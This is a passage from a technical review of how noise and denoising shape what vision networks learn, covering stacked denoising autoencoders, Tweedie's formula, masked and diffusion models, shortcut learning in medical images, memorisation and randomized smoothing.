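Surprisingly, the denoising network did badly on digits with random backgrounds. Vincent and colleagues say the deep belief network did well on them because independent random pixels match its assumptions, so it leaves them out of its code. The denoising network probably did badly because it learns to remove only the noise added during training. The random background is part of the clean image, so the network has to use part of its code to reproduce it. Emphasis reduces this burden by giving intact pixels less weight in the training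 error. With impulse noise and emphasis, the network's error fell to 8.52%, still well above the deep belief network's 6.73%.

Because fine-tuning changes all the weights, the table does not show how good the features were before the network saw any labels. A separate experiment tested this by giving the codes directly to a linear classifier. On rotated digits, its error was 43.47% with the raw pixels and 10.00% with the codes from the third layer. When the same network had random weights instead, the classifiers did worse with each additional layer, so the improvement came from the pretraining. In the best networks of 2008, the first layer typically had about 2,000 units for 784 pixels, more than enough to copy the input.

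These are good results for learning from few examples, but they concern only the sampling gap. The training and test images had the same kinds of rotations and backgrounds, and no network trained on plain digits was tested on rotated ones.

### Edges and strokes

Each unit in the first hidden layer has one weight for every pixel, so its weights can be displayed as a small picture, called a filter, that shows the pattern the unit responds to. In 2010, Vincent and colleagues used these filters to compare denoising autoencoders with ordinary ones on natural images.

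In experiments on 12-by-12-pixel patches of photographs, autoencoders with 200 hidden units learned filters with no recognisable structure when trained without noise. A bottleneck of 50 units gave only small blobs. Penalising large weights also gave blobs at best, across ten penalty strengths from 0.0001 to 1. With Gaussian noise at $\sigma=0.5$, the filters became edge detectors, which respond to a boundary between light and dark at a particular place and angle. Impulse noise on 10% of the pixels also produced edge detectors, and masking 55% of the pixels produced a mixture of edges and striped patterns.

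This result shows that noise can do more than penalize weights. The two are equivalent in a linear model, as shown earlier, and even in a non-linear network small noise acts roughly as a penalty on sensitivity. But $\sigma=0.5$ is not small, and with very little noise the filters looked like those of an ordinary autoencoder. However, other methods had already extracted edge detectors from photographs in the 1990s, and cells in the visual cortex respond to similar patterns. The evidence is also limited to visual inspection of the filters, with no measure of how many units had learned something useful.

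On MNIST digits, the researchers started several networks from identical random weights and varied only the fraction of masked pixels. With no masking, most filters still looked random and a few detected blobs of ink. With 25% and 50% masking, many more filters had a clear structure and responded to larger features, such as a slanted stroke or a loop. The same unit often detected a blob at lower masking and a stroke in the same position at higher masking.

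The features grew because heavier masking removes more of the adjacent pixels, which make a missing pixel easy to guess. With 10% masking, a missing pixel's four nearest neighbours are all missing only about once in 10,000 cases, so a detector for small blobs is good enough. With 50% masking, this happens once in 16 cases, and even when some neighbours survive, there are fewer of them, so the network does better if it combines evidence from further away.

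The amount of masking did not need careful tuning. On images of rotated digits with photographs as backgrounds, a wide range of masking levels gave a lower error than no masking.

Heavier corruption did push networks towards features that survive it, so the first step of the argument for training with noise holds up well here. But large features are not necessarily relevant. The letters in a hospital's marking are made of strokes too, and detecting them would help a network restore half-erased X-rays.

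### Why layer-by-layer pretraining disappeared

Without pretraining, a network with three hidden layers had an error above 89% on rotated digits over photographs, about what guessing among ten classes would give. Pretraining solved this problem, which other methods later removed. Part of the cause was the function $s$, whose slope is never more than a quarter. Leaving aside the weights, three layers therefore shrink the gradient by a factor of at least 64 on its way back to the first layer, which then learns very slowly.

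Researchers found simpler solutions. Rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, have a slope of 1 whenever they are active. Better initial random weights kept gradients from shrinking or exploding, and faster processors allowed longer training. Large labelled datasets also reduced the need to learn from unlabelled images. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, started from random weights and trained all its layers together on labelled images.

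Dropout and direct training with noise also replaced pretraining as a form of regularization. On the full MNIST collection, a stack of denoising autoencoders had an error of 1.28%, compared with 0.85% for the classifier that Poole and colleagues later trained directly with noise. The networks differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests why few people wanted the extra pretraining stage. By contrast, Vincent and colleagues found in 2010 that denoising pretraining always helped, while training on noisy images with labels sometimes helped slightly and sometimes did harm.

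Training one layer at a time is also limiting because the first layer must learn its features before the later layers exist. Vincent and colleagues expected better ways of using denoising to emerge, and suggested autoencoders with several hidden layers trained together. Masked autoencoders and diffusion models, covered in the next section, do train deep networks to undo corruption.

### Pointing back to the data

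Vincent and colleagues also explained geometrically why denoising should teach a network anything, using the thin, curved surface of realistic images described earlier. Shifting or rotating the object, or changing the light a little, moves an image along the surface, and the result still looks like a photograph. Random noise nearly always moves the image off the surface. To remove the noise, the network has to learn where the surface is and move the image back to it, farther for images that are farther away.

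*Denoising* (2024) explains that the best correction for small noise is a projection onto the plane that touches the surface at that point. This removes the part of the noise that points away from the surface and leaves the part that runs along it. In the earlier example of an image that can vary in 30 directions, about 1% of the squared length of the noise remains. This remainder turns the image into a slightly different but equally plausible one, and no denoiser can detect the change.

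The account has an exact form for Gaussian noise and squared error. Let $q(x)$ be the probability density of clean images, and let $g$ be the density of the noise. The density of noisy images is then a blurred version of $q$:

$$p(\tilde x)=\int q(x)\,g(\tilde x-x)\,dx$$

Differentiating the bell curve $g$ brings out a factor of $(x-\tilde x)/\sigma^2$, so

$$\sigma^2\nabla p(\tilde x)=\int (x-\tilde x)\,q(x)\,g(\tilde x-x)\,dx$$

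Now divide both sides by $p(\tilde x)$. The left side becomes $\sigma^2\nabla\log p(\tilde x)$. The right side becomes the average of all the clean images that could have produced $\tilde x$, weighted by how probable each one is, minus $\tilde x$ itself. Under squared error that average is the best possible output, so the ideal denoiser is

$$r^*(\tilde x)=\tilde x+\sigma^2\,\nabla\log p(\tilde x)$$

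The gradient of the log density, called the score, points in the direction in which images become more probable fastest. Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2020), in *Solving Linear Inverse Problems Using the Prior Implicit in a Denoiser*, give this short proof and stress that the formula holds in a single step for any amount of noise. The density in the formula is that of the noisy images, so with a large $\sigma$ the network learns a blurred version of the data distribution.

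In 2011, Pascal Vincent proved that training an autoencoder to remove Gaussian noise is equivalent to fitting the score of the noisy data, if the network's correction has the form of a gradient. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, dropped that condition. They showed that any sufficiently flexible denoising autoencoder learns the score, and that for very small noise it is the score of the clean data. Statisticians had known the formula, now usually called Tweedie's formula, for decades. According to *A noise-corrected Langevin algorithm and sampling by half-denoising* (2024), Robbins published it in 1956 and credited it to Maurice Tweedie, and Miyasawa found it independently in 1961.

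Alain and Bengio illustrated the result with points along a spiral in two dimensions. They trained a denoising autoencoder with 1,000 hidden units on 10,000 points and drew its correction at each location as an arrow. Near the spiral, the arrows pointed to the closest part of it. Halfway between two arms, they shrank to zero because the pulls from both sides cancel. An autoencoder can therefore leave an input almost unchanged even when nothing like it occurs in the data, so a small correction is not a reliable sign that an image is familiar.

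The pictures were the two best-looking results of several runs. In another example, where the training noise was too weak, the arrows far from the spiral pointed in useless directions, and some led to a spot with no data. The formula describes an ideal denoiser, which a trained network approximates only where noisy training images reach. An image from a very different source may lie well outside that region.

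### The Gaussian case

The formula becomes simple arithmetic if the clean data follow a bell curve. Take one direction in the space of images, with mean zero and variance $s^2$. Adding noise raises the variance to $s^2+\sigma^2$, and the score of a bell curve with that variance is $-\tilde x/(s^2+\sigma^2)$. The best output is therefore

$$r^*(\tilde x)=\tilde x-\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}\,\tilde x=\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}\,\tilde x$$

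With $\sigma=1$, the denoiser keeps 90% of the input's component along a direction with variance 9, but only 9% along a direction with variance 0.1. The less the training data varies along a direction, the more the denoiser shrinks the input along it.

Pretorius, Kroon and Kamper (2018), in *Learning Dynamics of Linear Denoising Autoencoders*, proved that a linear denoising autoencoder trained by gradient descent converges to this same factor in each direction. An ordinary weight penalty can match it only if the penalty's strength varies by direction, so noise in effect adapts the penalty to the data. When training starts from small weights, the penalty also delays learning, whereas noise does not. Their predictions were close to their measurements on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and non-linear autoencoders behaved broadly similarly.

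A feature's variance has nothing to do with its relevance. Suppose that, in a collection of images with 3,072 values each, overall brightness differs from camera to camera with a standard deviation of 0.1. All the values move together, so the variance in this direction is $3072\times0.01\approx31$. Suppose also that a small lesion shows up in nine values, which vary together with a standard deviation of 0.05. The variance in that direction is about 0.02. If $\sigma=0.3$, the denoiser keeps 99.7% of the difference between cameras and 20% of the lesion. The signs of a disease that is rare in the training data have an even lower variance, since most images don't show them.

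### Unfamiliar images

The denoiser's ideal output is always an average of clean images from the training distribution. *Physics Matters in PnP* (2026) states this property formally. If every X-ray in the training data follows some rule, the denoiser applies that rule to new X-rays, whether or not the rule is medically relevant.

The hospital example shows how far this can go. At the first hospital, the lung shadow and the bright marking give the network the cues $(1,3)$ for every patient with pneumonia and $(-1,-3)$ for every other patient. The best denoiser for these data is

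$$r^*(\tilde x)=(1,3)\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\tilde x_1+3\tilde x_2}{\sigma^2}\Big)$$

Now a patient with pneumonia arrives at the second hospital, which does not use the marking. The cues are $(1,-3)$, so with $\sigma=1$ the output is $(1,3)\tanh(-8)$, or almost exactly $(-1,-3)$. The denoiser has removed the shadow. It never saw a label, but it learned that lungs without a marking are clear, and it corrected the image accordingly. Even a classifier that looked only at the lungs would then miss the pneumonia. (Some systems do clean images before classifying them, which a later section discusses.)

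The example is extreme because its rule has no exceptions. If 1% of the first hospital's patients without a marking had pneumonia, the denoiser would still nearly erase the shadow at $\sigma=1$, turning $+1$ into $-0.86$. But at $\sigma=0.5$ it would return $+0.94$, because the shadow would stand out enough from the noise to outweigh the rule. The denoiser pulls an image towards the training data most strongly when the image is very noisy and the case is rare.

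Experiments with digits show the same pull. When Vincent and colleagues encoded a digit with their stacked network and decoded it with some random variation, the network restored a missing hole in the loop of a 6. It sometimes straightened a 7, and sometimes opened the loop of an 8 so that it looked like a 3. Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli started from pure noise. They repeatedly moved the image a small step in the direction of the denoiser's correction and added a little fresh noise. With a denoiser trained on MNIST, this gradually produced handwritten digits. Diffusion models generate images in a similar way.

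Computed tomography (CT), which reconstructs an image from X-ray measurements at many angles, provides a more practical test. When there are few angles, software has to fill in what is missing, and a denoiser can help because it has learned what images look like. In *Learned Regularization for Sparse-View CT* (2026), a denoiser trained on MNIST digits beat total variation, a standard rule that favours flat areas with sharp edges, by 3.84 decibels on digits. (A gain of 3 decibels halves the squared error.) On pictures of clothing, it did worse than total variation, while a denoiser trained on clothing did 2.21 decibels better. The two systems differed only in the denoiser's weights, so the failure came from what the first one had learned from digits.

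Diffusion models can fail in the same way. *A Stability Benchmark of Generative Regularizers for Inverse Problems* (Denker, Hertrich and Neumayer, 2026) tested several on CT and found that they were sensitive to distribution shift and could add convincing structures that were not in the patient or object. Smaller learned methods, which make weaker assumptions about the image, tended to be more robust.

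However, the pull does not always cause visible damage. *FB-GDM* (2026) used a model trained only on faces to sharpen 30 blurred ImageNet photographs, and no face-like features appeared in the results. A possible explanation, from Denker and colleagues, is that the training data matter less when the measurements determine more of the image. A blurred photograph of a boat still shows the boat's outline, so the model has little room to add a face, whereas a faint lesion in a noisy scan leaves the denoiser much more to fill in.

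## Masked and diffusion models, and whether reconstruction teaches what recognition needs

Researchers stopped pretraining networks layer by layer but kept training them to restore corrupted images. Masked autoencoders and diffusion models both learn this way, with many layers trained together on millions of images. They restore and generate images very well. It is less clear that what they learn helps a network recognise objects, or keep recognising them in images from a new hospital.

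### What goes in and what the network predicts

A masked autoencoder cuts an image into square patches, hides most of them (often 75%) and predicts the missing pixels. The encoder processes only the visible patches, which reduces the computation needed for training. A decoder combines their codes with placeholders for the hidden patches and fills in the pixels. After training, engineers discard the decoder and use the encoder for recognition. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deconstructing Denoising Diffusion Models for Self-Supervised Learning* that the placeholders mark which patches are missing, whereas Gaussian noise leaves no part of the image clean.

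A diffusion model learns to remove Gaussian noise of many strengths. For a clean image $z_0$ and noise level $t$, training produces the noisy image

$$z_t=\gamma_t z_0+\sigma_t\,\varepsilon,\qquad \gamma_t^2+\sigma_t^2=1$$

where $\varepsilon$ is fresh noise with standard deviation 1. The network usually predicts $\varepsilon$ instead of the clean image. Either one gives the other, because $z_0=(z_t-\sigma_t\varepsilon)/\gamma_t$, but the choice changes how much each noise level counts. An error in the predicted noise becomes an error $\sigma_t/\gamma_t$ times as large in the image, so predicting noise weights squared image errors by $\gamma_t^2/\sigma_t^2$. This weight is 99 when $\sigma_t^2$ is 0.01 and about 0.01 when $\sigma_t^2$ is 0.99. The best prediction is $-\sigma_t$ times the score from the previous section, which is why a trained model can turn pure noise into a picture step by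 step.

| Model | Input | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Early denoising autoencoder | Whole image with noisy or deleted pixels | Whole clean image |
| Masked autoencoder | Visible patches and the positions of the hidden ones | Pixels of the hidden patches |
| Diffusion model | Noisy image, noise level and sometimes a class label | The added noise |

Many diffusion models work on a compressed image. In the one Chen and colleagues studied, a separate network first reduces the 196,608 numbers of a 256-by-256 colour picture to 4,096, and noise is added to those.

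### Which ingredients matter for recognition

Chen and colleagues changed this diffusion model step by step into something like the autoencoders of 2008. After each step, they trained a linear classifier to label ImageNet photographs from the features in the first half of the network. This test, called a linear probe, leaves the features unchanged.

The original model scored 57.5%. Removing the class labels that helped it generate images raised the score to about 62%, perhaps because the network then had to encode the class itself. The compression network had also learned partly from a classifier trained on labelled images, and removing that influence lowered the score by about four points. Training less on extremely noisy images then raised it by four points, to 63.4%. By then the generated pictures had gone from 11.6 to 93.2 on a standard measure where lower is better, so a model evidently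 doesn't need to generate good pictures to learn good features.

Where the noise was added had the largest effect. Adding Gaussian noise to the pixels of full-size images gave only 23.6%, compared with 65.1% for adding it to a compressed version. The compression was just principal component analysis of each 16-by-16 patch, and it worked best when it kept 16 or 32 of the patch's 768 numbers. Most of the other modern additions were unnecessary. A version that took in a noisy picture and output the clean one scored 64.5%, and still scored 61.5% with a single noise level.

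A likely reason is that neighbouring pixels in a large photograph are nearly equal, so a network can remove much of the pixel noise by local averaging, without representing what the picture shows. Noise added to the compressed version disturbs whole patches, so the network has to use evidence from elsewhere in the image. Chen and colleagues compare this disturbance to masking. Heavier masking had a similar effect on the early autoencoders, whose detectors changed from responding to blobs to responding to strokes.

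### High variance and low information

Balestriero and LeCun (2024) object to pixel reconstruction itself in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*. Squared error weights each pattern by how much it varies across images. Most of the variation among photographs comes from broad patterns of light and colour, which reveal little about whether a picture shows a cat.

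They tested this on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. They ordered the directions in image space by variance, deleted some of them from every image, and trained an ordinary classifier on what remained. Accuracy was 45% when they kept the highest-variance directions, which hold 90% of the variance, and 55% when they kept the lowest-variance directions, which hold only 20%. The two sets overlap, so their shares of the variance add up to more than 100%. The mismatch between the directions needed for reconstruction and those needed for recognition was larger for photo datasets with backgrounds, higher resolution or more classes. For images without backgrounds, such as digits, both tasks needed much the same directions.

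An autoencoder also learns low-variance directions last, because they contribute little to its loss. This would explain why these methods need long training. Chen and colleagues' simplified model scored 65.0% after 400 passes through ImageNet, 67.5% after 800 and 69.6% after 1,600.

Reconstruction error doesn't show whether a model has learned the directions useful for recognition. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Balestriero and LeCun found that autoencoders with the same reconstruction error could differ in classification accuracy from 50% to almost 90%. The more accurate ones had also been trained with labels, which did not make their reconstructions worse.

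### Why Gaussian noise does not help a linear autoencoder

Balestriero and LeCun proved that Gaussian noise cannot correct the mismatch in a linear autoencoder. Suppose that the code has room for $K$ numbers, fewer than the image has. Along a direction with variance $\lambda$, the best denoiser keeps a fraction $\lambda/(\lambda+\sigma^2)$ of the input, as the previous section showed. Including that direction in the code lowers the average squared error by

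$$\frac{\lambda^2}{\lambda+\sigma^2}$$

The autoencoder therefore keeps the $K$ directions for which this expression is largest. The expression increases with $\lambda$ for any $\sigma$, so these are always the $K$ directions with the highest variance. Noise rescales the numbers in the code, but a linear classifier trained on the code can undo the rescaling, so its predictions stay the same.

Noise increases the advantage of high-variance directions. Without noise, reconstructing a direction with variance 9 lowers the error 90 times as much as reconstructing one with variance 0.1. With $\sigma=1$, the ratio is about 890.

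Masking can change which directions the autoencoder keeps, because the damage depends on the image. Suppose that one patch varies on its own with variance 2.5, while two other patches always vary together, each with variance 1. If the code has room for one number, an autoencoder trained without noise records the lone patch, since 2.5 is more than 2. Any amount of Gaussian noise leads to the same choice. If training deletes each patch with probability $\nu$, the two options lower the error by

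$$\text{lone patch: } 2.5(1-\nu),\qquad \text{pair: } \frac{4(1-\nu)}{2-\nu}$$

Above 40% masking, the pair is the better choice because when one of its patches is missing, the other can replace it. At 75% masking, the pair lowers the error by 0.80, compared with 0.63 for the alternative.

Masking thus favours features that several parts of an image share. Objects have such features, but so do backgrounds and hospital markings that cover several patches. In Balestriero and LeCun's calculations, masking made the features more useful for classifying CIFAR-100. On a set of Arabic digits, where reconstruction already suited the task, masking patches larger than a single pixel made the features less useful. The best patch size varied with the dataset, so an engineer without labels would not know which size to choose.

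### How far the proof reaches

The proof does not fully apply to non-linear networks. The early autoencoders learned edge detectors only when trained with noise. They had more hidden units than pixels, enough to keep every direction, so in a linear model the noise would have made no difference to a classifier. The noise clearly changed what the non-linear units learned, although edge detectors are not necessarily more useful for telling classes apart.

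Chen and colleagues provide better evidence about recognition. Their largest model, trained with Gaussian noise on compressed patches, reached 75.0% on the linear probe, close to the 75.8% of a masked autoencoder of the same size. They did not train a version without noise, so it is uncertain how much the noise contributed. Balestriero and LeCun put a masked autoencoder's accuracy at about 50% without masking and 74% with it, which suggests that training a model to undo some corruption matters a lot. But the 23.6% for noise on full-size pixels is consistent with Balestriero and LeCun's pessimism about Gaussian noise.

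Chen and colleagues got good features after discarding low-variance directions, although Balestriero and LeCun found those directions more informative. But Chen and colleagues discarded them within each of 256 patches. Even 16 numbers per patch come to 4,096 per image, which is enough to preserve outlines, so mostly fine detail is lost. Both results would make sense if information about the class lay mainly at scales between the broad patterns of light and the finest detail, but neither study tested this directly.

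### Predicting representations instead of pixels

A network can also learn without labels and without reconstructing any pixels. In joint embedding, training makes two randomly altered copies $x'$ and $x''$ of an image and adjusts the encoder $f$ so that their codes agree:

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\,\|f(x')-f(x'')\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\,[f(x')f(x')^\top]=I$$

Without the constraint, the encoder could make the loss zero by giving every image the same code. Practical methods prevent this in different ways.

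Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, compared the two approaches in linear models. Their images contain useful features and nuisance features, such as differences between cameras. The random changes in training include extra nuisance variation, $\alpha$ times as strong as the real variation. They worked out how large $\alpha$ must be for the encoder, given unlimited data, to keep the useful features and drop the nuisance. If training makes no other changes to the images, reconstruction requires

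$$\alpha^2>\frac{\lambda}{s}-1$$

where $\lambda$ is the largest nuisance variance and $s$ is the smallest useful one. For joint embedding, any $\alpha$ above zero is enough.

In the previous section's example, brightness differences between cameras had a variance of about 31, and a small lesion had a variance of about 0.02. Reconstruction would drop the camera differences in favour of the lesion only if training exaggerated those differences about 37-fold, which would turn most images solid black or white. Joint embedding would need only a slight random change in brightness, because the two copies of an image would then differ in brightness but would still show the same lesion. Adding Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.3$ to every pixel obscures the lesion, which raises the required exaggeration to about 83-fold for reconstruction and twofold for joint embedding.

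If the nuisance is weaker than the useful features, reconstruction is the safer choice because it needs no extra nuisance variation. For joint embedding, engineers still have to know roughly what the nuisance is to imitate it. The theory also assumes that the nuisance is unrelated to the label, in which case supervised training learns to ignore it given enough data, whatever noise engineers add. This result does not apply to shortcuts, because they are related to the label.

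In experiments with deep networks, Van Assel and colleagues applied ImageNet-C corruptions to photographs. As Gaussian noise increased from the weakest level to the strongest, the accuracy of a masked autoencoder's features fell from 61.6% to 44.8%, while that of DINO, a joint-embedding method, fell from 67.6% to 59.0%. Pixelation and zoom blur also hurt the masked autoencoder more than DINO. But DINO normally also trains with random blurring and colour changes, so the difference may not come only from what the networks predict.

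Chen and colleagues' comparison on clean ImageNet photographs shows how much the results depend on the test. The table gives accuracy in percent for two network sizes. MoCo v3 is another joint-embedding method.

| Method | Linear probe, smaller | Linear probe, larger | Fine-tuned, smaller | Fine-tuned, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 76.7 | 77.6 | 83.2 | 84.1 |
| Masked autoencoder | 68.0 | 75.8 | 83.6 | 85.9 |
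| Gaussian noise on compressed patches | 66.6 | 75.0 | 83.7 | 84.7 |

Joint embedding performs better than reconstruction when the features stay fixed, but reconstruction does slightly better after fine-tuning on labelled images. Reconstruction is therefore a good starting point for learning to recognise objects, although its features are harder for a linear classifier to use. During fine-tuning, the network can also learn shortcuts from the labels.

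### Training DINOv2 on noisy images

Joint embedding works poorly when all the available images are noisy. In *Ditch the Denoiser*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested DINOv2, a successor to DINO, on ImageNet with added Gaussian noise. The noise had a standard deviation of 255 on a scale from 0 to 255, enough to make many pictures unrecognisable. DINOv2's linear-probe accuracy fell from 79.0% with clean images to 51.0% with noisy ones.

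The remedy is a curriculum, a training schedule that moves from easier to harder examples. First, a denoiser, trained only on the noisy images, cleans the training set. DINOv2 then trains on the cleaned images for 30 epochs and on the noisy originals for 70. An extended version keeps a frozen copy of a network trained on cleaned images and penalises the new network when its output for a noisy image differs from the frozen copy's output for the cleaned version of that image. Neither version needs the denoiser after training.

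| Training | $\sigma=100$ | $\sigma=255$ |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy images throughout | 70.7 | 51.0 |
| Curriculum | 70.9 | 53.5 |
| Curriculum with frozen copy | 72.1 | 55.8 |
| Separate denoiser, also used in testing | 73.1 | 57.2 |

(A second table in the same work gives 54.9% instead of 55.8%.) The frozen copy had trained for 100 epochs, so this version also used more computation.

Part of the benefit is faster learning. On a 100-class subset with the stronger noise, the version with the frozen copy reached 54.6% accuracy after 200 epochs, compared with 35.8% for ordinary training. After 1,000 epochs, the gap had narrowed to 59.6% versus 56.8%. The gains carried over to clean photographs, where models trained on the noisiest version of the full ImageNet reached 65.6% with the frozen copy and 61.6% without any curriculum.

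In this work, noise is a defect in the data rather than a remedy, and training on clean images remains far better. The curriculum would suit fields such as astronomy or low-dose scanning, where clean images may not exist. Lu and colleagues tested it only with synthetic noise, so it is unknown whether it would help when the telescope or scanner changes.

### Classifying by denoising

When denoising serves only to prepare features, a classifier trained on them can still rely on a shortcut. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, avoid the separate classifier. They train a diffusion model to predict the noise from a noisy image and its label. To classify a new image, they add noise to it, run the model with each possible label, and choose the label that gives the smallest average error:

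$$\hat y=\arg\min_y\ \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon,t}\,\|\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,y)-\varepsilon\|^2$$

The earlier two-weight network nearly stopped learning once it had used the marking to make the loss small. A denoiser has to restore the lungs as well as the marking, so it keeps learning about both. Li and colleagues saw this difference when they trained a text version of their method to detect toxic comments. On the comments where the shortcut worked, an ordinary classifier's gradients soon shrank to almost nothing, but the generative classifier's did not.

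They used five benchmarks. In Waterbirds, the background usually matches the type of bird. In CelebA, the network must detect blond hair, which few of the men have. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of tissue from several hospitals, one of which appears only in the test. FMoW contains satellite images, with test images from a later period. CivilComments is the text task. The "shifted" columns give accuracy at the new hospital for Camelyon17, in the worst-scoring region for FMoW, and on the worst-scoring group for the other three. All figures are percentages.

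| Benchmark | Ordinary, same source | Generative, same source | Ordinary, shifted | Best of four non-generative methods, shifted | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

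This is the best evidence so far that a denoising model can resist shortcuts. On Camelyon17, which has a natural shift between hospitals, accuracy fell by 7.5 points for the generative classifier and 16.9 for the ordinary one. On CelebA and CivilComments, and perhaps on Camelyon17, the generative classifier also showed effective robustness, meaning higher accuracy under the shift than expected from its accuracy on the original source. On Waterbirds and FMoW, its advantage was just higher accuracy on both the original and the shifted data.

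The diffusion model had 395 million weights, against 26 million for the smallest ordinary image classifier. Larger classifiers did little or no better than the smallest, though they were still much smaller than the diffusion model. On CivilComments, Li and colleagues compared networks of identical size and design, and the generative one was still more accurate on the worst group, at 61.4% against 35.7%. When they replaced the pretrained compression network with principal component analysis, accuracy rose to 93.8% at the new hospital in Camelyon17 and fell to 61.7% on the worst Waterbirds group, which was still far above the other methods.

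Li and colleagues used a simple model with two main cues to study when the advantage disappears. The true cue has mean $y$ and standard deviation $s$. The shortcut has size $B$ and matches the label in 90% of cases. Their generative classifier, linear discriminant analysis, gives each cue a weight equal to the difference between its class averages divided by its variance within a class. With unlimited data, the average contributions are

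$$\text{true cue: } \frac{2}{s^2},\qquad \text{shortcut: } \frac{1.6B}{0.36B^2}\,B\approx4.4$$

The size of the shortcut cancels out, so a bright marking counts no more than a faint tint. This improves on Gaussian noise, which left the bright marking dominant. If $s=0.15$, the true cue contributes 89 and the classifier is almost always right. If $s=0.6$, the cue contributes only 5.6, and the classifier mislabels about 37% of the images on which the shortcut is wrong. In Li and colleagues' simulations with $s=0.6$, the generative classifier did worse than an ordinary one both with and without a shift.

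A shortcut that always matches the label, as the marking at the first hospital did, has no variance within a class, so this classifier would rely on it completely. The method helps when the true cue is more consistent than the shortcut, but labels for faint pneumonias may well be less consistent than a marking.

Later work challenges the general claim in the title. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues, in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, compared generative and ordinary classifiers of nearly equal size on tabular data, and several families of language model on text, including CivilComments. When the shortcut was easy to pick up, the purely generative classifiers had competitive average accuracy but did much worse on the worst group. The study did not test diffusion models on images, so the Camelyon17 result stands, but generative training alone evidently does not guarantee that a classifier will avoid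 shortcuts. *Chroma-VAE* (2022) had already reached the same conclusion with a different type of generative model. It found that such models tend to store a shortcut in a small part of their latent code, and used this to separate the shortcut from the rest.

Computation is another obstacle. With two classes and 100 noise samples for each, classifying one image takes 200 runs of the network, and Li and colleagues call the amount of computation impractical at present.

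### When a denoiser memorises its training images

On Camelyon17, a diffusion model 5.5 times as large did significantly worse at the new hospital, which Li and colleagues attribute to overfitting. A denoiser can overfit to the sample in an unusually literal way. If training involves only the images $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the output that minimises the training loss is

$$r^*(\tilde x)=\frac{\sum_i x_i\,e^{-\|\tilde x-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\|\tilde x-x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

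This is the weighted average that Koistinen and Holmstrom derived, with images in place of labels. When $\sigma$ is small, nearly all the weight goes to the closest training image. A diffusion model that reached this minimum could generate only copies of its training images.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues (2023) described how diffusion models copy their training images when they have few and usually produce new pictures when they have many. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, found that training time explains much of this change. They trained models on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces, and counted a generated face as memorised if its closest training image was less than a third as far away as the second closest.

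With a network of 4 million weights, picture quality stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training images. Memorisation began after about 300 steps per training image, or 300,000 steps for 1,000 images. Stopping training between those two points therefore gives good, original faces. With 32,768 images, the losses on training and test images were still close after 11 million steps. In larger networks, quality levelled off sooner and memorisation also began sooner.

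Bonnaire and colleagues found that a larger training set delays memorisation in proportion to its size, even when every step uses every image, so that all the models have seen each image equally often. Less repetition of each image therefore doesn't explain the delay. They argue that networks first learn the smooth part of the score, which is nearly the same for any large sample of faces. The sharp detail that singles out individual training images takes longer to learn, especially when there are many images.

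By these figures, a model trained on about 330 images starts to copy them just as its pictures become good, and with fewer images it starts to copy before then. Collections of scans showing a rare disease are often that small, although the threshold for scans could be quite different. More scans from the same hospital would delay the copying, but they would not correct a false rule that holds in all of them, such as that lungs without a marking are clear.

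## Using noise and denoising at prediction time

Most of the methods so far add noise during training and then let the network classify a clean image. Engineers can also add noise to the image they want to classify. If they classify many noisy copies and take a majority vote, they can prove that no sufficiently small change to the image would alter the answer. If they instead remove the added noise with a diffusion model, the model may also remove some of the image's unusual features, which helps if those are grain from a poor sensor but does harm if they include a tumour.

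### A vote over noisy copies

Researchers call the vote randomized smoothing. They developed it as a defence against adversarial perturbations, which are changes too small for people to notice that somebody has computed in order to make a network err. Given a classifier $f$, the smoothed classifier is

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr[f(x+\varepsilon)=c]$$

where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the winning class has a probability of at least $p>\tfrac12$, then $g$ gives the same answer for every change to the image that is shorter than

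$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the length of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all its pixel values. $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, the radius $R$ is therefore about 0.64.

The proof looks for the worst classifier that fits the known facts. Suppose that $f$ labels 90% of the noisy copies of a picture "cat", and somebody then changes the picture by $\delta$. The change moves the whole cloud of noisy copies a distance $\|\delta\|$. The vote for "cat" falls fastest if the region that $f$ labels "cat" ends at a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Such a boundary starts out 1.28 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, and the move uses up $\|\delta\|/\sigma$ of them, so the share of "cat" votes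 drops to

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\|\delta\|/\sigma\big)$$

A change of length 0.3 would lower the probability from 90% to 75% at worst. The worst-case probability reaches 50% exactly when $\|\delta\|=R$. The argument needs no assumption about how $f$ works, so it applies to networks of any size. No radius larger than $R$ can be proved from $p$ alone.

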